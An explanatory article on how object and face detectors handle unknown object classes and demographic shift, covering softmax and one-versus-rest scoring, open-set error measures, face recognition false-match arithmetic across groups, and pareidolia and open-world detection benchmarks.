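# Robustness of face and object detectors to unknown classes and demographic shift

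## What do detectors and recognition systems do, and what can differ between training and use?

An object detector is a model that draws boxes around the objects in an image and gives each box a class ("person", "car", "dog") and a confidence score. A face detector does the same for a single class, the human face. A face recognition system compares each detected face with stored photographs to identify the person. Police forces, border agencies and shops use face recognition.

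Developers train a detector on images in which annotators have marked objects from a fixed list of classes. PASCAL VOC, long a standard collection, has 20 classes. The people in training images are whoever happened to be in the pictures. For *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled about half of a widely used face detection benchmark by perceived ethnicity and sex, and about 71% of what they labelled showed White people. On a real street, a detector encounters objects that are not on any such list, and the demographic mix of the crowd may be very different from the benchmark's. "Robustness" covers both mismatches, but they are different problems, and fixing one can make the other worse.

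### From photograph to boxes

A detector might be given a photograph of a shopping street with four pedestrians and a mannequin in a shop window. Its list of classes includes "person" but has no class for mannequins.

Detectors differ in how they cover the image. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") models divide it into a grid and predict several boxes with class probabilities for each cell, all in a single pass through the network. Two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify each one. *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* (Dhamija, Günther and colleagues, 2020) describes the core operation in both cases as taking a region and estimating how probable each known class is there.

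A detector initially produces far too many boxes, often several around one pedestrian, and two filters remove the excess. The confidence threshold discards every box that scores below a set value. Non-maximum suppression then keeps the best-scoring box among those that overlap heavily and drops the rest. In *Watchlist Challenge*, Kasım, Boult and colleagues (2024) ran a contest on outdoor photographs of a university campus. One entry used typical settings, dropping boxes that scored under 0.5 and then removing duplicates that overlapped by more than 0.4.

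Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if an annotator's box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels to the right, the shared area is 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels, the total area is 24,000, and the IoU is 0.67. Evaluators choose a minimum IoU, commonly 0.5. Kasım and colleagues used 0.2 because some of their reference boxes were inaccurate.

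A predicted box that reaches the minimum with a real object of the right class is a true positive. A box with no such partner is a false positive, and a real object with no matching box is a false negative. There is no useful count of true negatives, since nobody labels the places where nothing is, and *A Robust Deep Learning Framework for Prominence Detection through Composite Feature Representations* (2026) gives this as the reason why plain accuracy is uninformative for detectors. Evaluators use two ratios instead:

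- Precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of boxes that are right.
- Recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real objects that the detector finds.

Suppose the detector returns five "person" boxes for the street photograph. The table lists them in descending order of confidence, and each row gives the precision and recall for all boxes down to and including that row.

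| Confidence | What the box holds | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Pedestrian | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | Pedestrian | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.70 | Mannequin | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | Pedestrian | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.30 | Patch of shadow | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

The fourth pedestrian gets no box. With the threshold at 0.5, four boxes remain, and precision and recall are both 0.75. At 0.8, only two remain, so precision rises to 1.00 and recall falls to 0.50. *TargetFinder* (2026) describes a common way to pick a threshold, which is to plot the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) against the threshold and look for the peak. Here, 0.5 is the better of the two thresholds, with an F1 of 0.75 compared with 0.67 at 0.8.

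Allowing fewer false boxes can sharply reduce the share of faces a detector finds. The best detector in the campus contest found 98% of faces at a threshold that allowed one false box per image. When Kasım and colleagues tightened the threshold to allow one false box per thousand images, the same detector found 26%.

Average precision (AP) summarizes the trade-off in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) sets out the usual steps, which include smoothing the curve by giving each level of recall the highest precision found at any greater recall. In the example, precision is then 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, 0.75 for recall between 0.50 and 0.75, and zero beyond that, because the detector misses the fourth pedestrian at every threshold. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75,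 or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. mAP@50 uses a minimum IoU of 0.5, and mAP@50:95 averages over ten minimums from 0.5 to 0.95.

Average precision, the standard measure, does not separate errors caused by unknown objects from other false detections, or show which people a detector misses. If a pedestrian detector reports a mannequin and a patch of shadow as pedestrians, both count as the same kind of mistake, although only the mannequin is an object from outside the list of known classes. Dhamija and colleagues criticize the standard test protocols for this reason, and measures such as absolute open-set error (A-OSE) and wilderness impact (WI) isolate the errors that unknown objects cause. Average precision also pools all pedestrians, so evaluators compute recall separately for each demographic group. For face detection, this is the share of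 a group's faces in the test that the detector finds.

### Detection, verification and identification

Face detection determines only whether an image contains a face and where it is. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the further steps needed to identify the person. Software crops and aligns the face, and a neural network converts it into a list of numbers called an embedding or template. The network is trained to produce similar templates for two photographs of the same person and dissimilar templates for different people. Comparing two templates gives a similarity score. In the campus contest, the baseline system used 512 numbers per face, averaged the templates of ten photographs for each enrolled person, and scored each comparison by the cosine of the angle between the new template and the stored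 one.

Verification compares two images to decide whether they show the same person, as when a phone checks a live picture against an identity card. The system gives the two images a similarity score and counts the pair as a match if the score is at or above a threshold. The system's owner sets the threshold, and so also sets the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that count as matches.

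Identification compares a new face, called the probe, with every face in a reference database to determine who the person is, if they are in the database. In an investigation, the system may return a fixed number of the best candidates, whatever their scores, for a human to examine. In automatic use, it returns only candidates whose scores are above the threshold, so the list may be empty. If the person is not in the database, a search without a threshold still returns candidates, all of them wrong.

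A mated search is a search for a person who is enrolled; a non-mated search is for a person who is not. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of software that British police use, defines an error measure for each:

- True positive identification rate, TPIR(N, R, T): mated searches that return the right person among the candidates, divided by all mated searches.
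- False positive identification rate, FPIR(N, T): non-mated searches that return anyone above the threshold, divided by all non-mated searches.

N is the number of images in the database, R is the maximum number of candidates the system may return, and T is the threshold. A rate means little without these values. In that test, TPIR was 91.9% and FPIR 0.0% at a threshold of 0.9; at 0.8 they were 99.0% and 2.7%, and at 0.7 they were 99.8% and 32.6%. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 added less than one correct identification per hundred mated searches, but it produced wrong candidates in about thirty more of every hundred non-mated searches. Different algorithms score on different scales, so a threshold of 0.8 in one product can't be assumed to be equally strict in another.

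The size of the database matters because every enrolled face is another chance of a false match. If the comparisons were independent, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) for a database of N faces would be 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ, where FMR is the false match rate of a single comparison. This is close to N × FMR while that product is small. Grother gives the example of a casino that keeps a list of 500 known cheats and sets its system to an FMR of one in a million. Each honest visitor then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 such visitors a day would produce about five false alarms. With some algorithms, however, FPIR stays roughly constant as the database grows.

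### Two ways in which use can differ from training

The mannequin on the street is an unknown object. Dhamija and colleagues divide the possible contents of an image into a finite set of known classes that the detector is meant to find, and everything else, which is unlimited. Some of the rest, such as grass, trees and sky, appears in training as background, and the detector can learn to ignore it. Most of it never appears in training, and no dataset could sample it all. In the paper's opening example, a detector trained on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, which do not include elephants, labels an elephant "cow" with a confidence of 0.96.

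Newer designs depend less on a fixed list of classes. *Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025) surveys work towards models that find every object in a scene, whatever its class. Open-vocabulary detectors take class names as text at the time of use, but a user who types "person" and "car" has still made a list that leaves out mannequins.

Suppose that the fourth pedestrian, the one without a box, belongs to a group that was rare in the training images. She still belongs to a known class, because "person" is on the list, but the mix of people has changed. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a general account of such changes, which it calls subpopulation shift. It treats the training data and the data in use as mixtures of the same groups with different weights.

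A detector's overall recall can change with the mix of groups in the data, even if the detector and the difficulty of finding each group's faces stay the same. Suppose a face detector has a recall of 95% on group A and 80% on group B. Its overall recall is 93.5% on a test set with nine faces from A for every one from B, but 87.5% on a street where the groups are equally common. No mix can bring the overall recall below that of the worst-served group, so Yang and colleagues treat robustness to every possible mix as the same goal as doing well on the worst group.

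The mix of groups in the training data also affects what the model learns about each group. Yang and colleagues distinguish "attribute imbalance", where a group is scarce in training, from "attribute generalization", where it is missing altogether. A model tends to be less confident on members of a scarce group, so a detector with a fixed threshold misses more of their faces. A missing group is harder to handle because the model has to rely on features that all faces share.

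*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) makes the same distinction in more general terms. It separates semantic shift, in which new categories appear (such as a bicycle that the system has no category for), from covariate shift, in which the categories stay the same and other features of the image change (such as familiar objects at night). Demographic shift is a covariate shift, because the label "face" is still correct and only the appearance of the faces differs from what was common in training.

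*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states that a model should make no prediction for an unknown class. It should still make its usual prediction for people from an unfamiliar group, and do so as accurately as for anyone else. A remedy for one problem can therefore undo a remedy for the other. Raising the threshold in the street example from 0.5 to 0.8 removes the detection of the mannequin, but also that of the pedestrian who scored 0.60. If low-scoring pedestrians come mostly from one group, most of the newly missed pedestrians will come from that group too. A filter that discards anything unlike the training images carries a greater risk of this kind, because faces from a group missing from those images may also look unlike them.

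### A search for someone who is not enrolled

In identification, enrolled people are the known classes and everyone else is unknown, regardless of who appeared in the training data. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) therefore distinguishes unenrolled people who appeared in the training data from unenrolled people who did not. The system should return an empty candidate list for both groups.

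Kasım and colleagues required three things of the systems in their contest: an enrolled person should score highest against their own template, a stranger should score low against all 1,000 people on the watchlist, and a box that holds no face should count as a stranger. The recognition stage therefore has to reject the detector's mistakes, such as the mannequin described earlier. Just under half of the labelled faces in the test images belonged to unknown people. The top-ranked system identified 92% of the watchlist faces when the threshold allowed one false identification per image, and 11% when it allowed one per thousand images. These limits are per image, and a photograph can contain many faces, so they do not convert directly into an FPIR. When the organisers fixed thresholds on one part of the data and applied them to another, some systems kept their false identification rates, but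 the rates of others changed considerably.

This rejection problem is also a demographic one, because false match rates differ between groups. Grother breaks the number of false positives into three factors: who gets searched, who falsely matches whom and how often, and who is in the database. In his worked example, the database holds 20,000 people from one group and 80,000 from another. The probability of a false match is 1 in 100,000 between two members of the smaller group, 1 in 10 million between two members of the larger group, and zero across groups. For a person who is not in the database, the false positive rate is then about 0.2 (0.18 by the exact formula) if they belong to the smaller group and 0.008 if they belong to the larger. If the system searches 1,000 such people from each group, it produces about 208 false positives, 200 of them for people from the smaller group.

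If the crowd instead had 100 strangers from the smaller group and 1,900 from the larger, the same software, threshold and database would produce about 35 false positives. An operator who ran a trial on that crowd and then moved the cameras to an evenly mixed street would get roughly six times as many false positives as expected from the trial.

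## How does a detector respond to a kind of object it was never trained on?

A detector with no class for elephants can fail in two ways when an image contains one. It can draw a box around the elephant and label it as a class it was trained on, or it can treat the elephant as background and return no box for it.

Detectors often give unknown objects a wrong label with a high score. Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector behind the "cow" at 0.96, also returned "horse" at 0.93 in the opening example of Dhamija and colleagues, and RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, returned "cow" at 0.77. *Uncertainty for Identifying Open-Set Errors in Visual Object Detection* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2021) shows Faster R-CNN labelling sheep as cows and horses with confidences of 90 to 98%. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2022) shows a zebra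 labelled as a horse. An unknown object is more likely to be given a known class's label if it resembles that class, and more likely to go undetected if it resembles none.

Whether ignoring an unknown object counts as a failure depends on the detector's purpose. Dhamija and colleagues treat it as correct behaviour. A detector that counts customers in a shop can safely ignore a mannequin, but one in a car needs to detect an elephant in the road.

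A detector can miss an unknown object at several stages. A two-stage detector may never propose the region to its classifier. The classifier may label the region as background or score every class below the confidence threshold. *Tunable Hybrid Proposal Networks for the Open World* (2024) uses a single adjustable weight to control how selective the proposal stage is. When proposals depend mainly on telling labelled objects from everything else, the detector favours objects like those it has already seen. It finds more objects of unfamiliar kinds when proposals depend mainly on how well a box fits an object.

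### How an elephant comes out as a cow

Dhamija and colleagues sort detectors by how they compute class scores for an image region. Some early detectors, such as OverFeat, had no way to reject a region. Their probabilities for the known classes summed to 1, so they had to assign an elephant to one of those classes even if they had never been trained on elephants. Developers abandoned this design because it produced too many false detections.

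Faster R-CNN adds a background class, which it learns from regions without a labelled object. With the 20 PASCAL VOC classes, the classifier computes 21 raw scores per region. Softmax turns each raw score *s* into a probability by dividing eˢ by the sum of eˢ over all 21 classes. Suppose a region holds an elephant, and its four legs and heavy body give "cow" a raw score of 6. "Horse" gets 3, background gets 2, and the other 18 classes get 0 each. The sum is about 403 + 20 + 7 + 18, or 449 after rounding, so the probability is 0.90 for "cow" and 0.02 for background.

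Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. If all 21 scores were 4 lower, "cow" would still get 0.90. The number means that "cow" fits much better than the other 20 options, so it can be high even when "cow" fits badly.

A higher background score would not necessarily remove the box either. These detectors compare each class probability with the threshold separately and ignore whether background scored higher, because background can outscore the correct class even for known objects. At a threshold of 0.05, a region that scores 0.70 for background and 0.20 for "cow" still produces a box labeled "cow".

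RetinaNet scores each class separately as a yes-or-no question (one-versus-rest). This allows several objects in one region, such as a person on a chair with a cat on their lap, to all score highly. Each raw score *z* becomes 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the results need not sum to 1. An elephant belongs to none of the 20 trained classes, so all its scores should be low. But the "cow" score was trained only to separate cows from whatever else the training images contained, and an elephant may share the features that do this. If the raw scores are 3 for "cow" and 2 for "horse", the region scores 0.95 as a cow and 0.88 as a horse.

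YOLO detectors add an objectness score, an estimate of whether a region contains any object, and typically multiply it by the class score. YOLO's developers describe objectness as the probability that a region contains a *known* object. Dhamija and colleagues found that it is also high for many unknown objects, and they consider "generic objectness" a better name. For example, a detector never trained on elephants might give one an objectness of 0.9 and a class score of 0.8 for "cow", which makes the final score 0.72.

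Many detectors since 2020 have used transformers. DETR, which later designs built on, starts from a fixed number of learned vectors called queries, 100 in the original version. Each query collects information from the whole image and outputs one box with class scores. During training, an algorithm pairs every labelled object with one query, and the leftover queries learn to output "no object". DETR needs no region proposals or non-maximum suppression, but it still ends in a classifier. The original version uses softmax, with "no object" in place of background, and later variants such as Deformable DETR use one-versus-rest scores. These detectors can therefore still label an elephant as a cow in the ways already described. *Detecting the open-world objects with the help of the Brain* (2023) reports that its own design makes fewer such errors than OW-DETR, a transformer built to label unknown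 objects.

### Unbounded open-space risk

An example with a single feature shows why an unfamiliar object can score higher than a familiar one. Let *x* measure how bulky a four-legged body is. The training cows lie near *x* = 5 and everything else in the training images lies near *x* = 1. A one-versus-rest classifier might learn the raw score 2(*x* − 3), which gives a typical cow a probability of 0.98 and a typical non-cow 0.02. An elephant at *x* = 9 has a raw score of 12 and a probability above 0.9999, higher than that of a typical cow, because there were no training examples near *x* = 9 to correct the classifier.

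Open space is the part of the feature space far from any training example of the known classes. Open-space risk is the fraction of the region a classifier labels as a known class that is open space. In the example, the classifier labels everything above *x* = 3 "cow", without limit, although the real cows take up only a short stretch around 5, so the risk is called unbounded. If the score instead fell with distance from the training cows, as exp(−(*x* − 5)²) does, the elephant would score about one in ten million, but the classifier would also reject an unusually bulky cow.

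Adding a background class does not solve this. With one known class plus background, softmax is the same formula as the yes-or-no score, applied to the difference between the two raw scores, so the elephant still gets a score of 0.9999. Dhamija and colleagues conclude that background classes and one-versus-rest training both help reject some unknown objects, but that neither bounds the risk.

### Known unknowns, unknown unknowns and mixed unknowns

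How a detector treats an object outside its list of classes depends partly on whether similar objects appeared in the training images. Dhamija and colleagues add a category, the mixed unknown, to an earlier division, which *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) applied to detectors.

| Type | Relation to the training images | Example for a PASCAL VOC detector |
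|---|---|---|
| Known | Present and labelled | Cow |
| Known unknown | Present, and treated as background | Grass, trees, sky |
| Unknown unknown | Absent | Elephant |
| Mixed unknown | Unlabelled, so its status is unclear | A tractor that may or may not be in some training photographs |

The mixed unknown is needed because, as Han and colleagues point out, an image can contain both known and unknown objects. Objects that count as unknown in a test may therefore have appeared unlabeled in the training images.

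Dhamija and colleagues also separate "unknown knowns", novel views of familiar things, from other known objects. Snow or rain, for instance, can make a detector misclassify an object from a class it was trained on. A pedestrian from a group missing from the training images is closest to this type.

Unlabelled objects teach the detector to ignore them. Suppose a training photograph shows a labelled cow next to an unlabelled tractor:

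1. The training software compares each candidate region with the annotators' boxes. The region around the cow overlaps a box marked "cow", so "cow" is its target.
2. The region around the tractor overlaps no box, so its target is "background". In a one-versus-rest detector the target is zero for every class, in YOLO it is an objectness of zero, and in DETR it is "no object".
3. For a background target, the softmax loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the background probability. The network reduces the loss by raising *p* for regions that look like the tractor.

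A detector trained on enough photographs containing unlabeled tractors tends to ignore tractors. It becomes less likely to give a tractor a wrong label and more likely to report nothing. This effect is limited to the kinds of object that appeared unlabeled in the training photographs.

A test mixes two kinds of error if it doesn't separate objects that appeared unlabelled in the training images from objects that were absent. If a detector labels a tractor "car" after seeing unlabelled tractors in training, it has failed at something it had a chance to learn. Miller and colleagues count this as an ordinary closed-set error and reserve "open-set error" for objects that were absent. To measure only open-set errors, they treat some of a dataset's labelled classes as unknown and delete every training image that contains them. They keep 15 classes and hold out 5 in PASCAL VOC, and keep 50 and hold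 out 30 in COCO, a larger dataset.

### The 2020 comparison and later numbers

Dhamija and colleagues compared Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet and YOLOv2, which represent the background-class, one-versus-rest and objectness designs, respectively. All three date from 2015 to 2017, so the results describe older detectors. According to Han and colleagues' summary, Faster R-CNN handled unknown objects better than the other two, and standard tests overestimated how well most detectors would do in open-set conditions. The comparison can't show that the background class was the reason for Faster R-CNN's advantage, because it included only one detector per design and the detectors differ in other ways. Only Faster R-CNN has a separate proposal stage, and each detector has its own network and training recipe.

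Han and colleagues later measured how unknown objects affect Faster R-CNN. Their version, trained on PASCAL VOC, reached an mAP of 80.1% on the ordinary VOC test. They then added COCO images that contain no VOC classes to the test. With half as many COCO images as VOC images, mAP on the known classes was 78.0%, and the absolute open-set error, the count of unknown objects labelled as known classes, was 6,015. With equal numbers, mAP was 74.5% and the error was 12,409. With four times as many COCO images, mAP was 63.9% and the error was 48,618.

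Those counts grow almost exactly in proportion to the number of added images. The detector makes mistakes on unknown objects at a steady rate, so its precision depends on how many of them are in the images. An mAP from a test with few unknown objects is therefore a poor guide to how the detector will perform on a street with many.

In a different mixture, which included COCO images covering 20 non-VOC classes, mAP fell to 58.5% and the detector made 15,118 open-set errors. Unknown objects explain only part of that fall, because these images also contain VOC classes in COCO's more cluttered scenes. Raising the score threshold to 0.1 cut the errors to 11,941 and lowered mAP by about half a point. Most of the wrong labels therefore scored too high for a slightly stricter threshold to remove.

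### Face detectors and things that are not human faces

A face detector has only one known class, so its mistake on an unfamiliar object is to report a human face where there is none. Researchers have tested this with face pareidolia, the illusion of seeing a face in objects such as an electrical outlet or a coffee stain.

Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, collected about 5,000 web images of such illusory faces. Their annotators removed pictures with real human or animal faces and drew a box around each illusory one. The researchers then ran RetinaFace, a widely used face detector, with two different underlying networks, MobileNet and ResNet50. They computed average precision as if the illusory faces were the right answers, so a *low* figure is good news for anyone who wants only human faces. They also gave the detector further training on other kinds of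 face:

| Further training | MobileNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces (control) | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

The detectors trained only on human faces rarely detected illusory faces. Training on animal faces raised average precision on illusory faces by about 70% for one network and more than fourfold for the other, compared with the control. Training on illusory faces also improved the detection of real animals. A developer who adds animals to a face detector's training data should therefore expect more false detections on household objects.

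Hamilton and colleagues also offer a simple model of where false faces arise. A face needs exactly one correct feature, and no wrong ones, in each of four places (two eyes, a nose and a mouth). If each type of feature occurs at random with an average of λ per place, the probability of exactly one correct feature in a given place is λe^(−λ), and the probability that the three wrong types are all absent is e^(−3λ). Multiplying over the four places gives λ⁴e^(−16λ), which peaks at λ = 1/4. Under this model, false faces are rare on smooth surfaces, which have too few features, and on busy ones, which have too many wrong features. In tests on random noise, both human viewers and the researchers' retrained detectors found the most faces in images of medium complexity.

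Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, measured how often a detector finds a face in illusory-face images, which average precision does not show. They cropped 4,522 illusory faces from the same collection and ran another version of RetinaFace on each crop. The detector found a face in 51 crops (1.1%). The rate was 2.5% for illusory faces that annotators had described as human-like, 1.2% for animal-like ones and 0.1% for cartoon-like ones.

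YOLOv8, a general object detector, detected a "person" in 8.6% of the crops, but the face-like pattern was probably not the cause. On a subset of 400 images, Chen and colleagues also ran the detector on background crops from the same photographs. It detected a person in 6.5% of the background crops and 6.25% of the face-like crops.

The 1.1% figure does not apply to statues, dolls or drawings of people. "Cartoon-like" here describes how an outlet or a piece of wood looks to a viewer, and a statue matches the proportions and shading of a human face far more closely than an outlet does. The figure is also only a rough guide for real animals, because the collection excludes them.

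Models that choose between text descriptions behaved very differently on the same pictures. Chen and colleagues asked vision-language models, which take both images and text, whether each region was a human, animal, cartoon or alien face, or none of these. Among the 3,408 regions that annotators had not described as human-like, LLaVA-1.5 answered "human" for 56%, Qwen2-VL for 51%, and SmolVLM for under 5%. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, far behind current ones. Qwen2-VL also answered "human" for all 400 patches of plain colour, so its answers were not evidence that it had found a face. LLaVA-1.5 called none of the patches human with that prompt, but it called all of them human when the prompt mentioned a possible "face-like pattern".

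CLIP, an older model that scores how well an image matches a text, has a new form of the missing background class problem because it returns the best-matching description, however poor the match. With "none of the above" as the fifth option, the smaller of two CLIP models called 19% of intact regions human, but 86% of regions after Chen and colleagues had shuffled their pieces to destroy the face. When they used four texts per category and described the fifth option in concrete terms, such as "household objects without a face", the figure for shuffled regions fell to 22%. Many open-vocabulary detectors match images to text in the same way, so the wording of the alternatives may matter for them too.

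## How is performance on unknown objects measured, and do the measures agree?

A detector can mislabel an unknown object, ignore it, or, if it has an "unknown" label, use that label. The usual measures count different combinations of these outcomes, so they can rank the same two detectors in opposite orders.

Developers give a detector an "unknown" label in two ways. Some train "unknown" as an extra class. Others leave the detector unchanged and compute a second score for each box that passes the confidence threshold. This score estimates how typical the box is of the known classes, and boxes below a cut-off become "unknown". The second method can therefore relabel a box but can't recover an object the detector missed.

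### Eight measures on one invented test

Suppose an evaluator runs two detectors, A and B, on the same test images. Some contain 20 known objects and no unknown ones, and the others contain 10 unknown objects and no known ones.

| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Known objects detected correctly | 16 | 16 |
| Known-class boxes on background | 3 | 22 |
| Unknown objects labelled as a known class | 3 | 4 |
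| Unknown objects labelled "unknown" | 3 | 5 |
| Unknown objects ignored | 4 | 1 |
| "Unknown" boxes on background, in the known-object images | 1 | 2 |
| "Unknown" boxes on background, in the unknown-object images | 0 | 13 |

B ignores fewer unknown objects than A, but it also draws far more boxes around nothing. Each detector comes out ahead on four of the eight measures:

| Measure | What it counts | A | B | Better |
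|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute open-set error (A-OSE) | Unknown objects labelled as a known class | 3 | 4 | A |
| Normalised open-set error (nOSE) | A-OSE / all unknown objects | 30% | 40% | A |
| Wilderness impact (WI) | Relative loss of precision on known classes | 0.158 | 0.105 | B |
| Unknown recall | Unknown objects labelled "unknown" / all unknown objects | 30% | 50% | B |
| Unknown precision | Correct "unknown" boxes / all "unknown" boxes | 75% | 25% | A |
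| Unknown average precision | Area under the precision-recall curve for "unknown" boxes | 0.30 | 0.125 | A |
| FPR95 | Detections in unknown-object images that keep a known label | 50% | 18% | B |
| AUROC | How well the second score separates the two sets of images | 0.73 | 0.88 | B |

WI is P(K) / P(K∪U) − 1, where P(K) is the precision on known classes when the test contains only known objects, and P(K∪U) is the precision when it also contains unknown ones. For A, these are 16/19 and 16/22, because three unknown objects have become false positives, so the WI is 0.158. *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026) gives an equivalent form, which is the number of false positives caused by unknown objects divided by the number of all other boxes predicted as known classes, here 3/19. The paper reports WI at the threshold where recall on known classes is 0.8, which is also the recall of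 both detectors here.

B has the better WI even though it mislabels more unknown objects. It also places 22 known-class boxes on background, which enlarge the denominator and make its WI 4/38. A detector can therefore improve its WI by making more false detections on background.

Unknown average precision depends on how the boxes are ranked by score. Suppose A's three correct "unknown" boxes score higher than its wrong one. Its precision is then 1.00 up to a recall of 0.30, so its average precision is 0.30. If one in every four of B's "unknown" boxes is correct throughout the ranking, its precision is 0.25 up to a recall of 0.50, so its average precision is 0.125. B's 15 wrong "unknown" boxes lower its average precision but don't affect its unknown recall.

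FPR95 and AUROC come from image classification and use only the second score. Both count every detection in the known-object images as correct and every detection in the unknown-object images as wrong, wherever the box is. FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The cut-off is set to keep 95% of the detections in the known-object images, and FPR95 is the share of detections in the unknown-object images that also score above it. In the example, 19 of A's 20 detections in the known-object images keep a known label, as do 38 of B's 40, so both are at 95%. In the unknown-object images, 3 of A's 6 detections and 4 of B's 22 keep one, so FPR95 is 50% for A and about 18% for B.

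AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random detection from the known-object images has a higher second score than a random detection from the other images, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROCs in the table are based on the assumption that the second score takes only two values, one for "known" and one for "unknown".

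B scores better on both measures because it labels 13 boxes that contain no object as "unknown". Neither measure counts objects that have no box. If A stopped drawing boxes around the three unknown objects it mislabels, its FPR95 would fall from 50% to zero, even though it would then miss seven of the ten unknown objects.

Rankings can also change with the confidence threshold. Suppose A's three wrong labels all score above 0.7, and B's four all score between 0.5 and 0.7. At a threshold of 0.5, A has the lower A-OSE, 3 against 4. At 0.7, B has the lower A-OSE, 0 against 3. Ammar, Kiselov and colleagues (2024), in *Open-set object detection*, object to A-OSE and unknown recall because both depend on a threshold that can mean different things for different detectors. *OSR-ViT* (2024) proposes average open-set precision, which does not depend on one cut-off. It summarizes the trade-off between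 counting every detection as known, which gives the highest mAP on known classes, and counting every detection as unknown, which gives the highest unknown recall.

The measures disagree in the same way on real detectors. Ammar and colleagues trained seven detectors, some of them variants of one another, on PASCAL VOC and tested them on images from VOC and COCO, treating COCO's 60 non-VOC classes as unknown. Han and colleagues' OpenDet had by far the lowest (best) A-OSE, 3,712, but its unknown recall of 14.5% was only the fifth best. RandBox had a higher recall, 20.5%, but also the highest (worst) A-OSE, 44,224.

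### What counts as an unknown object?

The measures disagree partly because researchers designed them for different tasks. A-OSE and WI suit a detector that should find known objects and ignore everything else, such as one that counts customers in a shop. Unknown recall suits a detector that should also find every unknown object. A narrower task is to find only the unknown objects that belong to the same broad category, or super-class, as the known classes. If the known classes are dogs and horses, the detector should report an elephant as an unknown animal, but it can ignore a suitcase.

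Finding *every* unknown object may not be a well-defined task. Training labels establish which known classes a detector should look for, but nothing establishes what else counts as an object. Ammar and colleagues ask whether trees and buildings are objects or background, and whether a person is one object or also a set of body parts and clothes. Image classification avoids this difficulty because the label applies to the whole image. A detector has to decide what to draw a box around, and a box around a sleeve can't be scored as right or wrong unless someone has settled whether a sleeve is an object.

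Precision on unknown objects cannot be measured fairly because there is no definition of what counts as one. Researchers have therefore relied on A-OSE and WI, which do not measure whether a detector finds unknown objects, and on unknown recall, which a detector could maximize by putting boxes everywhere. Restricting the task to a super-class, such as animals, solves the definition problem because annotators can usually agree on whether something is an animal. Average precision then works for unknown objects as it does for known ones.

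Measured by average precision, an ordinary detector did about as well as detectors built for unknown objects on some tests. On animals from OpenImages, a large public collection, OpenDet reached an unknown average precision of 33.0%, averaged over four ways of dividing the species into known and unknown. Faster R-CNN reached 34.2% without any special training, using a simple rule that labels a box "unknown" if its highest class score is less than 15 times the second highest. On vehicles, OpenDet reached 14.4% and the simple rule 15.9%. OpenDet did better on bird species (27.0% against 20.8%) and traffic signs (9.9% against 3.0%). The rule's cut-off was 3 for birds and signs instead of 15, so anyone applying it to a new set of classes would first have to choose a suitable value.

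There are several replies to the argument that finding every unknown object is ill-defined. Many categories are useful despite having unclear boundaries, and annotators can follow a written rule. *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection* (Liang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) adopted COCO's rule that objects are "individual instances that can be easily labelled". The system's purpose can also define what counts as an object. For a car, an object could be anything solid on the road that it should not hit, which excludes sleeves and includes a sofa that has fallen off a lorry.

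Super-classes make the grading consistent, but they leave out some of the objects that make the task important, such as the sofa. Ammar and colleagues count any detection outside the chosen super-classes as false. A sofa is neither a vehicle nor an animal, so a detector would get no credit for reporting it.

### A benchmark with many super-classes

Ammar and colleagues extended the idea from one super-class to many. Their OpenImagesRoad benchmark contains 228,153 road images with 1,120,348 labelled objects, divided into 50 known and 113 unknown classes. Within each super-class, the more common half of the classes are known if they have at least 60 examples, and the rest are unknown. The researchers used a corrected version of the OpenImages labels because, in the original, the same building could have two boxes, "skyscraper" and "tower". They also removed parts of objects, such as wheels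 and clothing.

The training set contains no images with labelled unknown objects. In the VOC and COCO test, by contrast, many VOC training images contain unlabelled objects from the 60 "unknown" classes. Ammar and colleagues call the first situation "unseen" and the second "unlabelled", and they knew of no earlier benchmark for the first.

The researchers also added two measures. AP-all pools all classes, so it measures only box placement. AP-sc accepts either "unknown" or a known class from the right super-class, so a helicopter labelled "airplane" counts as correct. The table compares OpenDet with OW-DETR++, the researchers' improved version of an earlier transformer, on images that contain only unknown objects.

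| Measure | OpenDet | OW-DETR++ |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown recall | 82.3% | 84.7% |
| Unknown average precision | 45.4% | 9.0% |
| AP-all | 32.5% | 56.4% |
| AP-sc | 11.7% | 37.9% |

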